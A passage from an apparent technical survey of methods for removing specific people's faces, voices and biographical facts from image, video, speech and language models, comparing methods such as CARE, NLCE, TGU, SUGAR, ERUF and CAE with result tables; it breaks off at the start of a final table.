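Suppose the first number in a vector means "this is a face" and the second identifies the target. The target is at (1, 1) and the retained people are all at (2, 0). With the gate at 1, projecting out (1, 1) moves the target to (0, 0), which removes the face along with the identity, and moves a retained person to (1, −1). With γ = 0.5, CARE's direction is proportional to (1, 9), which is almost entirely identity. Projecting it out moves the target to about (0.88, −0.10), which is still a face but no longer the target's, and moves a retained person to about (1.98, −0.22).

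On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CARE removed Bruce Lee and Marilyn Monroe more thoroughly than AdaVD did. The CLIP score for Bruce Lee was 30.8 in the original model, 20.7 after AdaVD and 18.4 after CARE. For Marilyn Monroe it went from 27.7 to 19.9 and 17.7. The retained people also changed less, as these FID scores show:

| Retained person | Bruce Lee removed, AdaVD | Bruce Lee removed, CARE | Marilyn Monroe removed, AdaVD | Marilyn Monroe removed, CARE |
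|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Lee | – | – | 7.88 | 5.92 |
| Marilyn Monroe | 6.68 | 3.29 | – | – |
| Melania Trump | 5.08 | 4.37 | 4.46 | 4.36 |
| Anne Hathaway | 6.39 | 5.07 | 5.43 | 5.01 |
| Tom Cruise | 13.11 | 5.89 | 9.33 | 4.53 |

When Upman and colleagues removed Melania Trump instead, CARE changed pictures of Anne Hathaway slightly more than AdaVD did (6.85 against 6.52). They attribute this to how entangled Melania Trump was with the retained people.

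These scores don't measure identity directly. MACE's FID scores for the same retained people were between 69 and 76, far worse than CARE's, yet in Sun and colleagues' test the detector still recognised 96.7% of retained people after MACE had removed ten. MACE probably changes how the model draws Tom Cruise but leaves him recognisable. For the erased person, a low CLIP score doesn't show whether the model drew a different man or no man at all. CARE's results on the celebrity detector, along with its face ratio, would help.

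CARE is also sensitive to γ. In a smaller test of removing Bruce Lee, a γ of 0.10 left the CLIP score at 30.0, so the method had removed almost nothing, while a γ of 0.20 lowered the score to 17.2.

The choice of retained people also matters. When Upman and colleagues used people related to Bruce Lee, the CLIP score rose from 17.2 to 22.9, and the FID for Tom Cruise rose from 6.5 to 10.0. If the retained people are too similar to the target, CARE protects the target as well. A developer therefore can't simply retain everyone who closely resembles the target, even though the geometry of lookalikes suggests that the edit is most likely to harm those people.

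### Two people in one picture

A user may ask for the target alongside someone else, and the method then has to change one face and leave the other alone. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Farashah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 150 prompts for each of three targets, such as requests for a portrait of the target together with a celebrity the model should still depict.

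Their method, NLCE, works in three stages:

1. It weakens the target's directions in the key and value matrices, then adds back some of what the target shares with similar people.
2. It runs the image network once to see which parts of the picture still respond to the target's name, and reduces the name's influence there.
3. It sets the image network's activations to zero in any region where the response is still strong.

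The extra run makes it slow, at 5.0 seconds per picture compared with 2.3 for UCE.

| Method | Anna Kendrick: target / retained person recognised (%) | Elon Musk: target / retained person recognised (%) | Bill Clinton: target / retained person recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, cross-attention version | 0.7 / 61.3 | 26.7 / 57.3 | 4.0 / 46.0 |
| UCE | 0.0 / 58.0 | 2.0 / 56.7 | 0.0 / 58.7 |
| MACE | 10.0 / 78.0 | 0.0 / 70.7 | 8.0 / 65.3 |
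| GLoCE | 1.3 / 94.7 | 0.7 / 95.3 | 0.0 / 95.3 |
| NLCE | 0.0 / 94.0 | 0.0 / 93.3 | 1.3 / 96.7 |

UCE removes the target but also loses the other person in about four out of ten pictures. NLCE does much better than UCE but barely better than GLoCE, an earlier method that adds a small module for each target and activates it only where the target appears.

The test may count some failures as successes. In Shi and colleagues' definition of the score, the detector gives each picture only its single most likely name. If that definition is taken literally, a picture that still showed both people could count as a success if the detector assigned higher confidence to the retained person. Their example pictures do show the target replaced, but a score that checked each face separately would be more convincing.

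Results for Safe Latent Diffusion, the guidance method that barely affected Van Gogh's style, give some reason to worry that the two-person test is too easy. The method did almost as well as NLCE on that test, with the target recognised in at most 3.3% of pictures and the retained person in at least 92%. Yet in Upman and colleagues' tests it lowered Bruce Lee's CLIP score only from 30.8 to 28.2. The targets and prompts differ, so this isn't proof, but the two results are hard to reconcile.

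### Who or what appears instead

Many of these methods need a substitute, whether the developer chooses one or the method finds it. Sun and colleagues tried several while erasing 100 celebrities:

| Substitute | Erased people recognised (%) | Retained people recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 4.3 | 91.6 |
| "Cat" | 4.2 | 92.2 |
| "Car" | 4.5 | 94.7 |
| "Person" | 3.9 | 94.5 |
| "Celebrity" | 3.4 | 94.4 |

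The best replacements for a name are words for the same general kind of thing as the target. This fits the idea of a shared face prior, because an edit that still maps the name to a person can leave most of the face unchanged. The differences between replacements are small, though, and "car" does surprisingly well. This is partly a limit of the test, since a celebrity detector doesn't distinguish an anonymous man from a car, a difference that would be immediately obvious to a user who had asked for an actor.

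*GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) derives the substitute from the prompt itself. It projects the embedding of the target's name out of the prompt's CLIP embedding, rescales the remainder to length 1, and trains small add-on modules to produce pictures that match this remainder. For a prompt that puts the target on a beach, the remainder should still contain the beach, so nobody has to write a neutral version by hand. But if the prompt contains only the target's name, the two embeddings are the same and nothing remains. Even in longer prompts, the projection may remove "a person" along with the person's identity, because a name's embedding probably contains both.

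Using similar people as a guide creates a different problem. In simplified form, with its settings at full strength, NLCE's first stage multiplies the key and value matrices by

P = I − P_target + P_neighbours P_target

where P_target and P_neighbours project onto the directions of the target and of similar people. If the target is (1, 0) and the neighbours' direction is (0.6, 0.8), the target comes out as (0.36, 0.48), which points exactly the same way as the neighbours. NLCE finds the neighbours automatically from Wikipedia titles, and for Elon Musk they include Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Tim Cook.

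The later stages may remove this resemblance from the picture, but Shi and colleagues don't report which celebrities the detector named in place of the targets. In their flower tests, after NLCE erased alpine sea holly, a classifier labelled the new pictures as similar species such as clematis and oxeye daisy. This substitution is harmless for flowers, but with people it would raise the same consent problem as choosing a real person as the substitute.

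### Video and newer image models

Video adds a difficulty because the person moves, so the method has to follow the face from frame to frame. *EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested removing Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Queen Elizabeth and Taylor Swift from two open video models, CogVideoX-5B and HunyuanVideo.

EraseSAE trains a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features, on one layer of the video model. One half of the autoencoder learns the background and the other half learns the five people, with a separate group of features for each. To find the features that belong to Trump, for example, the method compares each feature's average activation μ on videos of him with its highest average μ_base on anything else, including the other four people:

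score = μ · max(0, ln(μ / μ_base))

A feature that averages 0.6 for Trump and at most 0.3 for anything else scores 0.6 × ln 2, or about 0.42. If it averages 0.6 for Trump but 0.7 for Obama, it scores zero. The method also drops features that fire in too few of the videos.

While the model generates a video, the selected features show where the target is at each step. EraseSAE turns this into a mask M and changes the prediction only inside it:

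ε̂ = ε(x, c) − s · [ε(x, c) − ε(x, n)] · M

Here c is the user's prompt, n is a version of it with a safe substitute, and s is the strength. Where M is 0, the prediction does not change. Where M is 1 and s is 1, the model uses the substitute's prediction. The video model's weights never change, so the method is avoidance, although Wang and colleagues describe the erasure as permanent.

After the edit, the celebrity detector still recognised the target in 8.0% of cases on CogVideoX-5B and 19.2% on HunyuanVideo. It recognised the four other people 58.6% and 61.5% of the time. These rates are low partly because the detector also misses many people in the unedited models' videos, and the other methods did about the same or worse. VideoEraser, which edits the prompt's embedding, reduced recognition of Trump to 3.0%, but the others were recognised only 52.1% of the time.

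The features were fairly specific to each person. On average, 76% of a selected feature's activation across the five people came from the intended person, compared with 37% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 20% if features responded to everyone equally. All five people are extremely famous and have quite different faces. Features for two actors who look alike would probably overlap more. Adding a sixth person would probably mean retraining the autoencoder, because each person's group of features is set aside before training.

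There is much less evidence about newer image models. Sun and colleagues also applied orthogonal erasure to FLUX.1 [dev] by editing its embedding layers. They show pictures with Elon Musk removed but give no recognition rates. Farashah and colleagues ran TEA on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 [dev], but only to remove nudity and, on Stable Diffusion 3.5, artists' styles.

The nudity results suggest that scores from Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not carry over to newer models. Sun and colleagues tested orthogonal erasure with prompts designed to get around such edits, and 5% of the prompts still produced nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 43% on FLUX.1 [dev]. Some of that difference may come from the detector. Farashah and colleagues checked TEA's pictures from FLUX.1 [dev] under the same kind of attack. The usual nudity detector flagged 48% of them, including pictures of clothed people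 with bare shoulders, while a second model that judged the whole picture flagged 16%. Celebrity detectors could have a similar problem with newer models' pictures, so a test of removing people from FLUX would first need to check how well the detector works on FLUX pictures.

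## Retraining models that copy a face or voice from a sample

A developer can erase a celebrity's name from an image model because the model has learned to connect that name with a face. A voice-cloning model doesn't need such a connection, because it can copy a person's voice from three seconds of audio, even if that person wasn't in its training data. The model may therefore contain nothing about that person for the developer to delete.

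Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, found that deleting speakers' recordings from the training data does little to stop a model from cloning their voices. They trained VoiceBox, a speech model designed by Meta, on about 50,000 hours of English speech, then trained it again from scratch without ten of the speakers. The average similarity between those speakers' recordings and the model's clones of their voices fell from 0.708 to 0.687.

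The alternative is to train the model to respond differently to one person's recording. This changes the model's weights, whereas TruS, from Lee and colleagues, only changes activations during generation.

### Training a model to produce random voices

VoiceBox learns by filling gaps in recordings. It receives the text and the audio around a gap, and predicts the missing audio in the same voice. If it receives only text, it speaks in a voice that depends on the random noise it starts from. Teacher-Guided Unlearning (TGU), from Kim and colleagues, uses these random voices as examples of what the model should produce for the target person:

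1. Take a recording of the target person, with its transcript.
2. Give the transcript alone to a frozen copy of the original model, which reads it in a random voice.
3. Give the model being retrained both the transcript and the target's recording, and train it to produce the speech from step 2.
4. For the other 80% of training samples, use recordings of retained speakers and train the model to copy them as before.

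VoiceBox turns noise into speech gradually, and the network predicts the direction of change at each moment. If x₀ is the noise and x̄ is the random-voice speech, the halfway point is their average and the correct change is x̄ − x₀. Leaving out a tiny constant, the loss for the target person is

L_target = E‖(x̄ − x₀) − v(x_t, y, x_f)‖²

where v is the network's prediction, x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x̄ is the mixture at time t, y is the text and x_f is the target's recording. The loss for retained speakers, L_retain, has the same form but uses the speaker's real speech instead of x̄. The full objective is

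L = 0.2 · L_retain + 0.8 · L_target

Because x̄ has a new voice each time, the target's recording doesn't help the network predict x̄, so the network learns to ignore the recording.

The table shows the results for ten target speakers. Gradient reversal trains the model to do worse on their recordings, and divergence training trains it to produce outputs for them that differ from the original model's. Kim and colleagues' other method, SGU, uses real recordings of other people instead of generated speech.

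| Method | Similarity, target speakers | Similarity, retained speakers | Word error, target speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1 |
| Retrained from scratch without the targets | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0 |
| Divergence training | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2 |
| SGU | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5 |
| TGU | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4 |

Divergence training hides the voice by producing unintelligible noise, while TGU produces clear speech in a different voice. Kim and colleagues also measured real recordings for comparison. Similarity scores averaged 0.09 for pairs from two different people, with the middle half between 0.02 and 0.17, and 0.66 for pairs from the same person. TGU's clones of the target are therefore about as similar to the target as a stranger with a somewhat similar voice. Twenty-five listeners also rated the clones' similarity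 to the target low, at 1.28 out of 5, down from 4.44.

TGU also worked for a speaker outside the training data, reducing similarity from 0.678 to 0.186. The developer still needed recordings of that speaker to retrain the model.

### Why the substitute voice should vary

A simpler approach would be to change the target's voice in the same way every time. Kim and colleagues point out that a user could undo a fixed change in pitch and recover the voice. Even if the change couldn't be undone, a consistent response to one person's recordings could help someone trace the output back to that person.

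They therefore propose a randomness score called speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting (spk-ZRF). For each test recording, the retrained model reads a text with the recording as its sample, and the original model reads the same text without one. A speaker recognition model computes an embedding of each voice, and a softmax function turns each embedding into a list of probabilities, p and q. The score is

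spk-ZRF = 1 − (1/n) Σ JSD(pᵢ, qᵢ)

where n is the number of recordings and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they differ. A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the voices are as random as the original model's voices without a sample.

The original model scored 0.846 for target speakers while copying them closely. TGU raised the score only slightly, to 0.871.

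The score may also fail to detect a fixed voice. In a simplified example, voices lie on a line, and the original model's random voices fall at −1 or 1 with equal probability. The average squared distance between two random voices is 2, but the squared distance from a fixed voice at 0 to any of them is only 1. Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves much like squared distance when differences are small, so a model that always used one average voice could look more random than a model that picked voices at random. A plot of the voice embeddings is better evidence for TGU. It shows the model's outputs for different target speakers mixed together, with no visible link to whose recording the model was given.

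### Another voice model and more speakers

TGU worked less well in another model, StyleTTS2. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) adapted it by retraining only the part of the model that generates a representation of the speaker's style. Their version substitutes the style of a randomly chosen retained speaker, so it borrows from real people's voices.

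For one target speaker, retraining lowered similarity from 0.88 to 0.77. Swapping the target's recording for another person's before cloning lowered it to 0.63, so retraining achieved less than half the reduction of a perfect substitution. Adding a penalty for resembling the target and using a different training signal lowered similarity to 0.48, but raised word error on the target's clones from 2.7% to 7.9%.

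With 100 target speakers, the adapted TGU copied targets almost as closely as retained speakers, with similarity scores of 0.78 and 0.79 respectively. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suggest that, with so many targets, pushing the output away from one voice moves it towards another. Training time might also matter. Every run had 60,000 steps, so each of the 100 speakers received about a hundredth of the training that a single target speaker did.

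They also found that the voices of people outside the training data were somewhat easier to suppress. This is encouraging for private individuals, but the evidence is thin, with at most 15 such speakers and no listening tests.

Retraining doesn't stop someone from teaching the model the voice again. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the TGU model on about 15 minutes of speech from each target, similarity returned to 0.735, though one minute per speaker was not enough. They argue that this isn't true recovery because the model became bad at copying everyone else, and that an attacker with that much audio could train another speech model anyway. But the damage to other voices wouldn't matter to someone who only wants to clone the target.

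### Moving a face past the average

Researchers had already met the same problem with faces. EG3D is a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator. It draws a picture in one pass from a latent code, a list of numbers that determines the face. A separate inversion network can find a code for almost any photo, including photos of people who weren't in the training data. *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity* (Seo, Lee et al., 2024) introduced GUIDE, a method that retrains EG3D so that the target's code produces someone else.

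GUIDE starts from one photo. If w is its code and w̄ is the average code, then w − w̄ represents what sets this face apart. GUIDE picks a substitute on the opposite side of the average:

w_new = w̄ − d · (w − w̄) / |w − w̄|

The setting d is the substitute's distance from the average. With an average of (0, 0), a target at (3, 4) and d = 10, the substitute is (−6, −8). Using the average face as the substitute would be simpler, but a person who already looked average would hardly change.

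Training makes the generator draw from w the face it previously drew from w_new. It also makes the same kind of change for codes near w, which tend to show the same person, and penalises changes to the faces drawn from randomly chosen codes farther away. On people outside the training data, the similarity between the faces drawn before and after retraining was 0.03. The similarity was 0.12 when training aimed for the average face and left out the extra training terms.

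### Many faces and new photos

GUIDE damages other faces when a developer removes many people. SUGAR, from Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SUGAR*, trains a small network to choose a separate substitute for each target. The substitute should keep the general structure of the face but look like a different person to a face recognition model. SUGAR also estimates how much each weight matters for faces near the targets, and adds the penalty

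½ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

where θᵢ\* is a weight's original value, θᵢ is its new value and Fᵢ is its importance. Changing a weight of importance 10 costs ten times as much as making the same change to a weight of importance 1.

The table compares faces drawn before and after retraining. The retained people are from CelebA-HQ.

| People removed | Retained people, GUIDE | Retained people, SUGAR | Removed people, GUIDE | Removed people, SUGAR |
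|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.42 | −0.03 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.35 | −0.04 | 0.24 |

SUGAR preserves other people much better but hides its targets less thoroughly. After it removes 50 people, the scores for removed and retained people are only 0.11 apart.

Human judgments were more favourable. Nguyen and colleagues asked 60 participants to find the same person among five pictures, using 20 removed and 20 retained people. For each removed person, 80–100% of participants failed, about what guessing would produce. For retained people, participants succeeded 86% of the time with SUGAR and 1.9% with GUIDE. The GUIDE figure is strangely low, since guessing should succeed 20% of the time. Its distorted faces or the available answers may have led participants away from the right picture.

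GUIDE's substitute faces also formed a separate cluster in a plot of the generator's internal features, which could reveal that someone had asked for removal, while SUGAR's were mixed in with ordinary faces. But SUGAR's substitute for a given photo is fixed, unlike TGU's random voices, so it might still link several pictures of the same person.

A low score on the photo used for retraining doesn't guarantee a low score on others. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LEGATO*, tested both. Their method freezes EG3D and trains small modules between its layers, with 1.5 million adjustable numbers instead of GUIDE's 28.2 million. Each module changes the activation h in four small steps:

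h_next = h + 0.4 · f(h)

where f is a small trained network. An extra penalty discourages abrupt differences between steps, which is meant to protect other faces.

Similarity on the photo used for retraining was 0.00 for LEGATO and 0.02 for GUIDE. On other photos of the same person, it was 0.18 for LEGATO and 0.23 for GUIDE. The two methods differed more on other photos after three people were removed, when similarity was 0.20 for LEGATO and 0.47 for GUIDE.

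Ordinary LoRA-style add-on layers scored 0.16 on other photos of a single target, slightly better than LEGATO, although they changed retained faces more. Much of LEGATO's advantage over GUIDE may therefore come from training fewer weights. However, anyone who has the model's files can remove the modules and recover the original generator.

GUIDE's results vary between studies, so comparisons within one study are safer. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it hid its targets less well as their number grew, while in the SUGAR study it hid them better.

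### Portrait generators that take a photo

Newer portrait generators combine a reference photo with a text prompt. In FastComposer, for example, CLIP's image encoder turns the photo into an embedding, and a diffusion model uses it to draw the person in a new setting. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *IREU*, retrain only the encoder:

1. Use a face-swapping tool to put another person's face into a photo of the target, leaving the rest of the picture much the same.
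2. Encode both photos and subtract the embeddings, Δz = z − z_swap.
3. Keep the 40% of the numbers in Δz that are largest in magnitude and set the rest to zero.
4. Train the encoder to move the target's embedding towards z + 100Δz, using the reduced Δz, while keeping other people's embeddings where they were.

If the target's embedding is (0.5, 0.2, 0.9) and the swapped photo's is (0.1, 0.2, 0.8), the difference is (0.4, 0, 0.1). Keeping only the largest number, multiplying it by 100 and adding it to the target's embedding gives a goal of (40.5, 0.2, 0.9). Oddly, this moves away from the other person's face. A small step in that direction might exaggerate what makes the target distinctive. The method probably works because the step is so large that the result no longer represents the target, and smaller steps did hide the target less well.

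The table compares IREU with a version that changes the whole embedding, and with BIA, an earlier method that edits the diffusion network. The scores measure similarity between the generated face and the input photo.

| Method | People removed | Photo used for retraining | New photos of the target | Retained people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIA | 1 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Whole embedding | 1 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
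| IREU | 1 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| BIA | 5 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Whole embedding | 5 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| IREU | 5 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

Changing the whole embedding hides the five targets but ruins the generator for everyone else. IREU avoids this, and its scores on new photos don't get worse when it targets five people. The retrained encoder also worked in another generator, PhotoMaker, without further training. But because the encoder is easy to swap, a user with a copy of the generator could put back the original CLIP encoder, which is public.

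Arc2Face, another portrait generator, takes an identity embedding from a face recognition model instead of a general image embedding. To remove someone from it, Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues, in *PIU*, choose an anchor, another person whose embedding has a cosine similarity of about 0.2 to the target's. A much closer anchor would leave the target recognisable, while a very distant one could distort the faces. They then adapt the formula from Erased Stable Diffusion:

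ε_new = ε(anchor) − η · [ε(target) − ε(anchor)]

The terms on the right are the original model's noise predictions. If the anchor gives 0.20 for a pixel and the target gives 0.30, η = 1 trains the model to predict 0.10 for the target. With η = 0, it would learn to predict the anchor's 0.20. In tests on ten people, η = 0 wasn't enough, because similarity to the target stayed at 0.56.

PIU trains on random mixtures of the target's embeddings so that it covers more than the exact photos the developer supplied. A second loss, with ten times the weight, penalizes changes to the predictions for retained people. The researchers removed 50 people, each from a fresh copy of the model, and tested the results on held-out photos. Similarity to the target fell from 0.78 to 0.31, while the score for retained people fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. A perfect swap would still have scored about 0.2, which is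 the anchor's own similarity to the target. The anchors came from CelebA-HQ, so using them as substitutes raises the same consent problem as before.

### Telling the target from everyone else

A retrained model has to change its output when the sample comes from the target, and still copy the face or voice in anyone else's sample. The accompanying text can be the same in both cases, so the network has to identify the target from the sample. It learns to do this during training, so developers don't have to build a separate recognition step.

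PIU measures the effect of removing the loss that protects retained people. With the loss at its usual weight, their similarity score was 0.71 and their similarity to the anchor was 0.02. Without it, the scores were 0.23 and 0.40, so the model had started to turn other people into the anchor too.

TGU learned to distinguish targets fairly precisely from other people with similar voices. Kim and colleagues selected recordings of retained speakers that had a similarity above 0.40 to some recording of a target. TGU copied these speakers almost as well as the original model did, scoring 0.622 compared with 0.637, while SGU scored only 0.411. But when real recordings of the same person were compared, the middle half of similarities fell between 0.57 and 0.76, so many of the selected speakers were probably easier to separate from the target than a twin or a good impressionist would be. Kim and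 colleagues acknowledge that protecting one person could stop others with similar voices from using the model.

A separate filter can do worse than retraining. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested a filter that replaced any reference recording that a standard speaker recognition model matched to the target at its default threshold. Even with one target, similarity for retained speakers fell from 0.87 to 0.63, the same score as for the target, so the filter seems to have replaced almost everyone's recordings.

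The retrained network can also fail to recognise the target. A user might raise the pitch of the target's recording until the network treats it as someone else's, clone the altered voice, and then lower the pitch of the result. Kim and colleagues warn that users could reverse a pitch change made by the model, but they don't report testing a pitch change that the user makes before cloning.

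## Removing knowledge of a person from language models

Much of what a language model can reveal about someone comes from its training data, whereas a voice model copies a sample that the user supplies. Removing knowledge of a person from a language model means changing its weights so that it no longer gives the facts, however a user asks for them.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes requests to remove particular text from requests to remove everything about an entity, such as a person. A developer can remove a sentence by training the model not to produce it, but removing everything about a person usually requires collecting many samples about them and hoping that the effect spreads to information the samples left out.

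Unlearning a person often doesn't extend to every question that involves them. For example, a user can ask where the actor Jackie Chan was born, describe him without naming him, ask about him in another language, or ask who starred in *Rush Hour*. Chan also appears in the biographies of Sammo Hung and Yuen Biao, who made films with him. A model that had unlearned every sentence on Chan's own Wikipedia page might still name him when asked who worked with Hung. Removing that link would also remove a true fact about Hung.

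### Invented authors and real celebrities

Most research in this area uses one or both of two benchmarks, TOFU and RWKU.

TOFU contains profiles of 200 fictional authors invented by GPT-4. Researchers fine-tune a model on the profiles and then try to remove some of the authors, 20 of them in a common version called forget10. Because these authors exist nowhere else, researchers can also train a reference model on only the other 180 to see how a model behaves if it never learned about the 20. The forget quality score is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference in how strongly the two models favour true answers over false ones. A score near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference, though one may still exist.

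Unlike real people, TOFU's invented authors have little context in the model and few links to anything else, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Anchors to Supervision*. The invented authors don't appear in other people's biographies, and the model learned about them in one round of fine-tuning. TOFU therefore can't show whether a method can remove facts that a model learned from thousands of web pages.

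RWKU uses 200 real people, chosen for their popularity on Wikipedia, and 13,131 test questions. Some are fill-in-the-blank sentences about the target, some are direct questions about a fact, and others are designed to get around the unlearning, for example through role play or another language. RWKU also tests whether the model keeps closely related facts and its general abilities. But retraining a large model without text about a target such as Stephen King is too expensive, so there is no reference for how a model that had never read about him would answer.

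RWKU also scores a response by whether it contains the correct answer, or how much of it. A response that gives the wrong birthplace therefore scores as well as "I don't know." Everyone in RWKU is famous, so its results provide little evidence about private individuals. The fictitious authors in TOFU's dataset may be closer to private individuals in how little the model has learned about them, though not in how it learned it.

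### Making a familiar name look unfamiliar

Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, try to make a model process the target's name as it would a stranger's. They use the kind of features that Ferrando and colleagues found, which fire on familiar or unfamiliar names:

1. Run real people's names and TOFU's invented names through the model. Keep the features that fire much more often on one group than on the other, with a gap of more than 40 percentage points.
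2. Run the target's name alone through the model, and take the activation at its last token in a randomly chosen layer.
3. Adjust the model's weights to lower the "known" features and raise the "unknown" ones.
4. Repeat with other layers, and stop before the score on related facts has fallen by more than 10%.

The loss for one layer is

L = Σ_known max(z_j + c, 0) + Σ_unknown max(c − z_j, 0)

where z_j is the value of feature j before the autoencoder sets low values to zero, and c is 1 in the experiments. A known feature at 2 adds 3 to the loss, and an unknown feature at −0.5 adds 1.5. The loss reaches zero once every known feature is at −1 or below and every unknown feature is at 1 or above. Training then has nothing left to push on. By contrast, gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on text about the target, has no natural stopping point and can ruin the model.

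Yamashita and colleagues tested the method on 100 people from RWKU, using a fresh copy of the model for each person. The share of questions about the target answered correctly fell from 81.1% to 46.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 80.1% to 57.1% for Gemma 2 9B. This was a clear improvement over the best alternatives under the same stopping rule, which left the share at 56.9% and 71.6%, respectively. However, both models still answered about half the questions correctly.

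They also looked for traces of the target inside the model by checking which words in its vocabulary best matched the activation for the name. Gradient ascent left the share of target-related words almost unchanged, even after training intended to drive correct answers to zero. The feature-based method reduced it considerably, mostly in the middle and later layers. But this test used models trained much further than the ones that scored 46.8% and 57.1%, so it doesn't show how much remained in those.

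Che and Li's results give reason to doubt that such features hold the facts themselves. Changing how familiar a name looks may leave many of the facts in place, which would fit the scores.

### Suppressing a direction, then training the result in

*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) presents the entity representation unlearning framework (ERUF), which looks for a direction specific to one person instead of features for familiarity in general. The paper's main dataset contains 5,824 prompts based on 604 facts about ten singers and rappers and the band Queen, drawn from Wikipedia and Wikidata, a public database.

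ERUF finds each person's direction with the usual difference in averages, comparing the model's MLP activations on prompts about Taylor Swift, for example, with those on prompts that are mostly about the other musicians. It then adds a small module that weakens each activation's component along that direction. A gate controls the strength:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.6(z − 3)))

Here z is how many standard deviations the component is above its usual value. The gate is half open at z = 3, 96% open at z = 5 and 4% open at z = 1, so most unrelated text should pass through nearly unchanged.

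So far the method only steers the model, and anyone with the model could remove the module. ERUF therefore uses the steered model to produce training data. Whenever the gate opens, it records the prompt, the steered response and the original model's factual response. It then trains a LoRA to prefer the steered response, with extra penalties for the original facts and for the tokens in the person's name. Other terms in the training objective keep the model's behaviour stable on harmless prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the process takes about 15 hours on one graphics card.

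In a single run on TOFU's forget10 test, ERUF reached a forget quality of 0.99, compared with 0.45 for the best earlier method in the comparison, while the model's utility score stayed at 0.62. On the real musicians, Llama 3.1 8B mentioned the target's name in 1.1% of responses. Over the first ten tokens of a response, the probability it gave to words associated with the target fell to about 5% of its original level.

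ERUF directly penalises the name's tokens, so both of these measurements are close to what it trains on. When Mahmood and colleagues left out that penalty, the probability of associated words rose to 1.3 times its original level. Results were weaker on RWKU, a more independent test, so ERUF seems to remove a person's name much more thoroughly than the facts about them. For the four singers in both datasets, the average RWKU score fell from 0.74 to 0.36 on direct questions, but only from 0.79 to 0.60 on filling in blanks. Taylor Swift's fill-in score fell only from 0.90 to 0.80.

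Mahmood and colleagues also tried to recover the targets with indirect prompts. They counted an attempt as successful if the response named the target, contained at least 15% of a list of associated keywords, or gave the target's tokens enough probability. Success fell from 64% to 20% overall. Prompts in other languages still worked 33% of the time, and prompts that pressed the model for a specific answer worked 34% of the time.

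The results also vary between models. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the target's name appeared in 3.3% of responses, but the probability of associated words rose to 11 times its original level. In a small DeepSeek model, the name still appeared in 46% of responses on average. A developer would have to test each model separately, and would miss the problem in Qwen by checking only for the name.

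### Making many edits agree

Model editing methods change a fact in a language model by calculating a small correction to its weights. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) adapts these methods to remove a model's knowledge of a whole person.

One method treats each MLP as a store of keys and values. The model computes a key from the activation at the end of a name, and a weight matrix turns the key into a value that helps produce the answer. To make the model forget Jackie Chan, the method takes facts about him from Wikidata, such as his birthplace and films, and turns them into prompts with several phrasings. It selects the prompts whose keys best cover the variation among all the keys, and about 70 prompts are enough. For each prompt j, it then finds a vector δ_j that makes the model answer "unknown" when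 added to the activation h_j.

Finding these vectors separately causes trouble. Suppose two prompts about Chan have the same key, but one needs the change (1, 2) and the other needs (1, −2). A matrix always turns the same key into the same value, so the best compromise is the average, (1, 0), and neither prompt gets the change that it needed. Consistency-Aware Editing (CAE) therefore adds a penalty when an edited activation is far from the average of those before it:

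L_j = −log P("unknown" | prompt j, h_j + δ_j) + 0.05 · ‖(h_j + δ_j) − average of earlier edited activations‖²

This favours changes that work for all the prompts at once. The method then calculates the correction to the weights:

Δ = RKᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of R are the changes that the prompts need, and K holds the prompts' keys. K₀ holds keys for general facts, estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. This is the same least-squares solution that Unified Concept Editing uses to remove names from image models. CAE spreads the changes over several layers.

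On 100 people from RWKU, CAE reduced Llama 3 8B's score on the target person from 79.6 to 15.9. MEMIT and EMMET, two earlier editors that compute each prompt's change separately, reduced it to 26.6 and 29.0. On TOFU, CAE reduced the probability of the correct answers from 0.99 to 0.15 and kept the model's utility at 0.63.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from the consistency penalty. Han and colleagues varied its weight from 0.01 to 0.2 with little effect on the results, but the weights they list don't include zero. CAE also differs from the other editors in how it selects prompts.

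The edit depends on the person's name appearing in the prompt, so it is less effective when a question describes the person without naming them. In Llama 3 8B, the score on simple questions about the target fell from 0.72 to 0.09, but the score on questions that gave a fact and asked for the person fell only from 0.88 to 0.30.

### What happens to everyone else

The table shows RWKU scores before and after unlearning. The last column is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

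| Method and model | Target person | Closely related facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
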